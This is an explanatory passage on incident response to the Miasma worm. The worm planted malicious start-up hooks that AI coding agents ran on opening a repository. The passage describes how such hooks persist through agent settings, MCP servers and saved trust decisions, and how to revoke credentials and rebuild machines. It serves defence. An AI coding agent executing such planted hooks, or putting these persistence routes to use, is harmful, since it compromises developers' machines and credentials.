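Suppose a company with 200 developers discovers on a Thursday that one of its repositories contains a malicious start-up hook. The code host's log shows that the hook arrived on Monday. The company needs the log because the commit's own date may be false, as the dates on Miasma's commits often were.

The company first needs a list of machines that may have run the hook. The list should include every machine on which someone has cloned or updated the project since Monday, as well as build pipelines and cloud sessions that used the project. The coding agents' lists of trusted folders can narrow the search, though a developer who trusted a parent folder may not have a separate entry for the project's folder. Security software may have better evidence. Datadog Security Labs suggests looking for agents that started Git, Python, Node.js or a shell from inside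 a project, especially before the user had typed anything.

Meanwhile, the company should stop the affected accounts from pushing code or publishing packages. It can't wait for a complete list, because a worm like Miasma can spread within minutes. An administrator can block the accounts at the code host without each developer having to act. The company should close the infected repository completely but leave the others readable, because GitHub broke deployments for people the worm had never reached when it shut down 73 Microsoft repositories.

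Microsoft warns that closing a chat or disconnecting from a remote machine does not stop an agent's work. Disabling a cloud automation prevents new runs, but someone has to stop the current run separately.

The next step is to disconnect the suspect machines and revoke their credentials. Attackers can use a surviving credential to return, as may have happened with durabletask. Seventeen days after attackers published malicious versions of the package, someone used the same contributor's account to add Miasma to its repository. The most likely explanation for the reuse of the account is that the first clean-up missed a token or another form of access, but the contributor's machine could have remained infected, or a different leak could have exposed a new token.

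The evidence is firmer for mantine-datatable, where an old token survived the maintainer's clean-up. Neither creating a new token nor clearing an agent's saved approvals cancels the old token. Saved approvals only control when the agent asks for permission.

A company with many machines can easily miss a credential. If 30 machines each held four credentials and the company had a 98 per cent chance of revoking each one, the chance that at least one remained active would be 1 − 0.98^120, or about 91 per cent. The company should therefore cancel all access for each affected account at the service that issued it, instead of relying on developers to remember their tokens. It should issue replacements only to clean machines, because the attacker would get any new credentials placed on an infected one.

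Investigators then have to look for anything that could start the malicious program again. If the program has changed the user's own agent settings, as Miasma did, it can run again even after the project is deleted or marked as untrusted. OpenAI says Codex still loads the user's own hooks in an untrusted project, and Zed says its editor still starts tools that the user installed globally. Investigators also need to check MCP servers, terminal start-up files and saved trust decisions, because an earlier decision to trust the project may apply to a clean copy in the same place. Zed has a command that clears all saved trust decisions, and Claude Code has one that clears those for project servers.

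A machine that passes these checks may still be infected, because the malicious program had the developer's full access and could have hidden changes elsewhere. It is safer to rebuild every machine that ran the program. Developers should then clone their projects again instead of copying the old folders back, since a copied .git folder can contain a setting that starts a program.

Maintainers also have to check every branch in the repository, clear the pipeline's caches and rebuild any package released since Monday. They should allow pushes again only after that, because one infected branch is enough to put the worm back on a clean machine.
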